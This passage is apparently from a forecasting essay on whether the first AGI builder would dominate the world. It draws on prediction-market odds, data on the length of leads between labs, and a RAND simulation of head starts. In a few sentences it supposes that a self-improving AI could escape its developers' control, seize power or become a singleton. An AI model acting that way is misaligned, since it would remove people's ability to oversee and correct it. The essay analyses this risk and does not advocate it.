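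The company questions also apply only if AGI hasn't caused human extinction, and the singleton question has no such condition in its title. Somebody who expects an AI to seize control and kill everyone could therefore give a singleton 60% and corporate dominance almost nothing. The Metaculus employee who announced the series, in *‘Five Years After AGI’ Focus Week happening over at Metaculus*, personally put the chance of doom at around 60%. But in October 2026, the Metaculus forecast for human extinction five years after AGI was 1%, from 168 people, so the condition probably explains little of the gap unless forecasters expect an AI takeover to come later or to leave people alive.

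Manifold's *There will be only one superintelligence* sets a lower bar, since an AI could be more powerful than any one government without controlling the world. A commenter helping to define its terms explained that the outcome depends on whether the first superintelligence surpasses every government before anybody creates a second. The market closes in 2300, so its 18 traders have almost no financial reason to correct a bad price.

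The singleton forecast is shaky too. Forecasters disagreed widely (17–74%), and the median fell by 17 points as only five more people joined. Metaculus gives the newest five of 59 forecasts about 32% of the weight, enough to cause a fall of that size when opinions are so spread out. The series announcement advises readers to examine forecasters' reasoning before giving much weight to long-term forecasts. There is little to examine here, because the singleton question had three comments in November 2025 and the economy question had one in June 2026.

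### How long could a lead last?

*AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) uses "AI monotheism" to mean the belief that the first AGI will either lock in its owner's advantage forever or kill everybody. The advantage would come from self-improvement, because an AGI that speeds up AI research would turn a small lead into a large one before rivals could respond. Situational Awareness' *The Free World Must Prevail* applies the idea to states and predicts that whoever leads on superintelligence will have a decisive military advantage.

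There is already some evidence of a mild version of this. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding tool Codex, wrote in September that GPT-6 Astra had been "probably our biggest competitive advantage" before its general release. He added that it had let his team bring some plans forward by six months (Liberty, 2026, *Living One Model Ahead*). One executive's account of his own product isn't strong evidence, but the mechanism is plausible.

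In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) doubt that being first would be enough to gain what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a "decisive strategic advantage", one large enough to allow complete world domination. An AI at capability level 30 might give its owner such an advantage over a rival at level 15, but not over one at level 29. The leader would therefore need a long lead, and rivals could shorten it by stealing the model. AI companies' security is generally thought to be at level two or three of five, and only level five would stop a determined attack by a well-resourced state. A government that expected to lose could also sabotage or bomb the leader's data centres.

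In reply to the self-improvement argument, the two authors say that very fast self-improvement makes people more likely to lose control of the AI, and that a company that has lost control of its AI doesn't dominate. This is a good reason to lower the chance that the first builder dominates, but not to expect power to stay spread out, because the AI itself might become the singleton.

Leads have been short recently. The model in first place on Epoch AI's capabilities index has changed 17 times since February 2024, and the median time at the top was about seven weeks, according to The Decoder. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put the best of them 93 days behind on 3 December. Rivals can keep up by copying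 the leaders' methods or training on their models' outputs, but according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*, neither helps a laboratory overtake the leaders.

These gaps are much shorter than the 28 months that Metaculus forecasters expect between the first weakly general AI and the first superintelligence. The displayed range ran from 8.5 to 117 months. Even at the low end, a rival four months behind would have its own weakly general AI 4.5 months before the leader reached superintelligence.

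That comparison assumes that a four-month gap stays the same length. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) distinguishes calendar lag (the time since the leader was where the follower is now) from catch-up time (how long the leader could stop work and still be ahead). If AGI triples the leader's pace while the follower's stays the same, a calendar lag of four months becomes a catch-up time of twelve. The measured gaps also cover only released models, so they miss any advantage a laboratory gets from using its newest model in private.

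*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for the think tank RAND, simulates what happens to a head start in AGI. The model tracks the gaps between two economies in AI quality, AI use and hardware. Better AI leads to wider use, wider use produces experience that improves the AI, and the extra income pays for more hardware. Copying and wear narrow the gaps. Across 4,000 runs with randomly chosen settings, the follower eventually caught up in about a fifth, and the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years in about half.

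The length of the head start made little difference to whether the follower caught up. With fast-moving investment, the follower caught up in 20.4% of runs after a three-month head start and 21.6% after a two-year one. A longer head start mainly made the gap larger when it widened, with the share of hundredfold gaps rising from 45.8% to 62.0%.

The 80% figure partly reflects the settings Sytsma chose, so it isn't an 80% chance of dominance. Sytsma drew the parameter for AI's self-improvement evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, and any value above zero makes the gap widen, so 62.5% of the runs diverge whatever the other settings are. The model also covers whole economies rather than companies, and assumes that people keep control of AGI. Its timing is more useful here. Even with self-improving AI, a hundredfold gap took about ten years on average, so a first builder could be on its way to dominance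 and still not have achieved it when the Metaculus company questions are due to end.

### Why it still matters who is first

Some organisations could be more likely to dominate than others. One with better security would keep its lead longer, because its model would be harder to steal. OpenAI's charter may also help its competitors. If OpenAI joined a rival under its "merge and assist" promise, it would stop competing with that rival and start helping it, but OpenAI couldn't count on the same help from Anthropic or Google DeepMind.

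Even if every organisation were equally likely to dominate, each would use its power differently. Sytsma separates the capacity to dominate from the political intent to do so, and intent depends on who owns and directs the organisation. Anthropic is now publicly traded, while OpenAI is still private and overseen by a non-profit foundation. Ownership would largely determine who got rich, because few people expect companies to share the proceeds voluntarily. In October 2026, Metaculus forecasters gave a 1% chance that a "windfall clause", a company's promise to give away part of any enormous AI profits, would have taken effect five years after AGI.

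A company's safety policy could matter even if its lead lasted only a few weeks. In that time the company would decide whether to release the system, keep testing it or let it start designing its successor. If it chose badly and caused a disaster, rivals couldn't undo the damage by catching up.

Governments, rather than companies, may make some of these decisions. In June 2026, Metaculus forecasters gave a 23% chance that the US government would take control of an American AI company or project before 2029. A Kalshi contract with a deadline one year later stood at 40% that month, according to Octagon AI, a site that analyses prediction markets. Traders don't seem to think it matters much which company it is. Manifold's *Will the US government take control of OpenAI or its major technologies* stood at 21% in February, and the figure for Anthropic was 23% in April.

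The first builder's chance of dominating probably depends most on whether it is a company or a government. The US and Chinese governments are already military powers, while a company would have to become one. Suppose a government that built AGI first had a 40% chance of dominating and a company had a 5% chance. Forecasters give an 11% chance that a government will be first and 89% to everyone else, so governments would contribute 4.4 percentage points to the total chance of domination and companies about 4.5. Governments would then account for about half of the danger despite being unlikely to be first, and it would hardly matter whether Alphabet, Anthropic or OpenAI was ahead.
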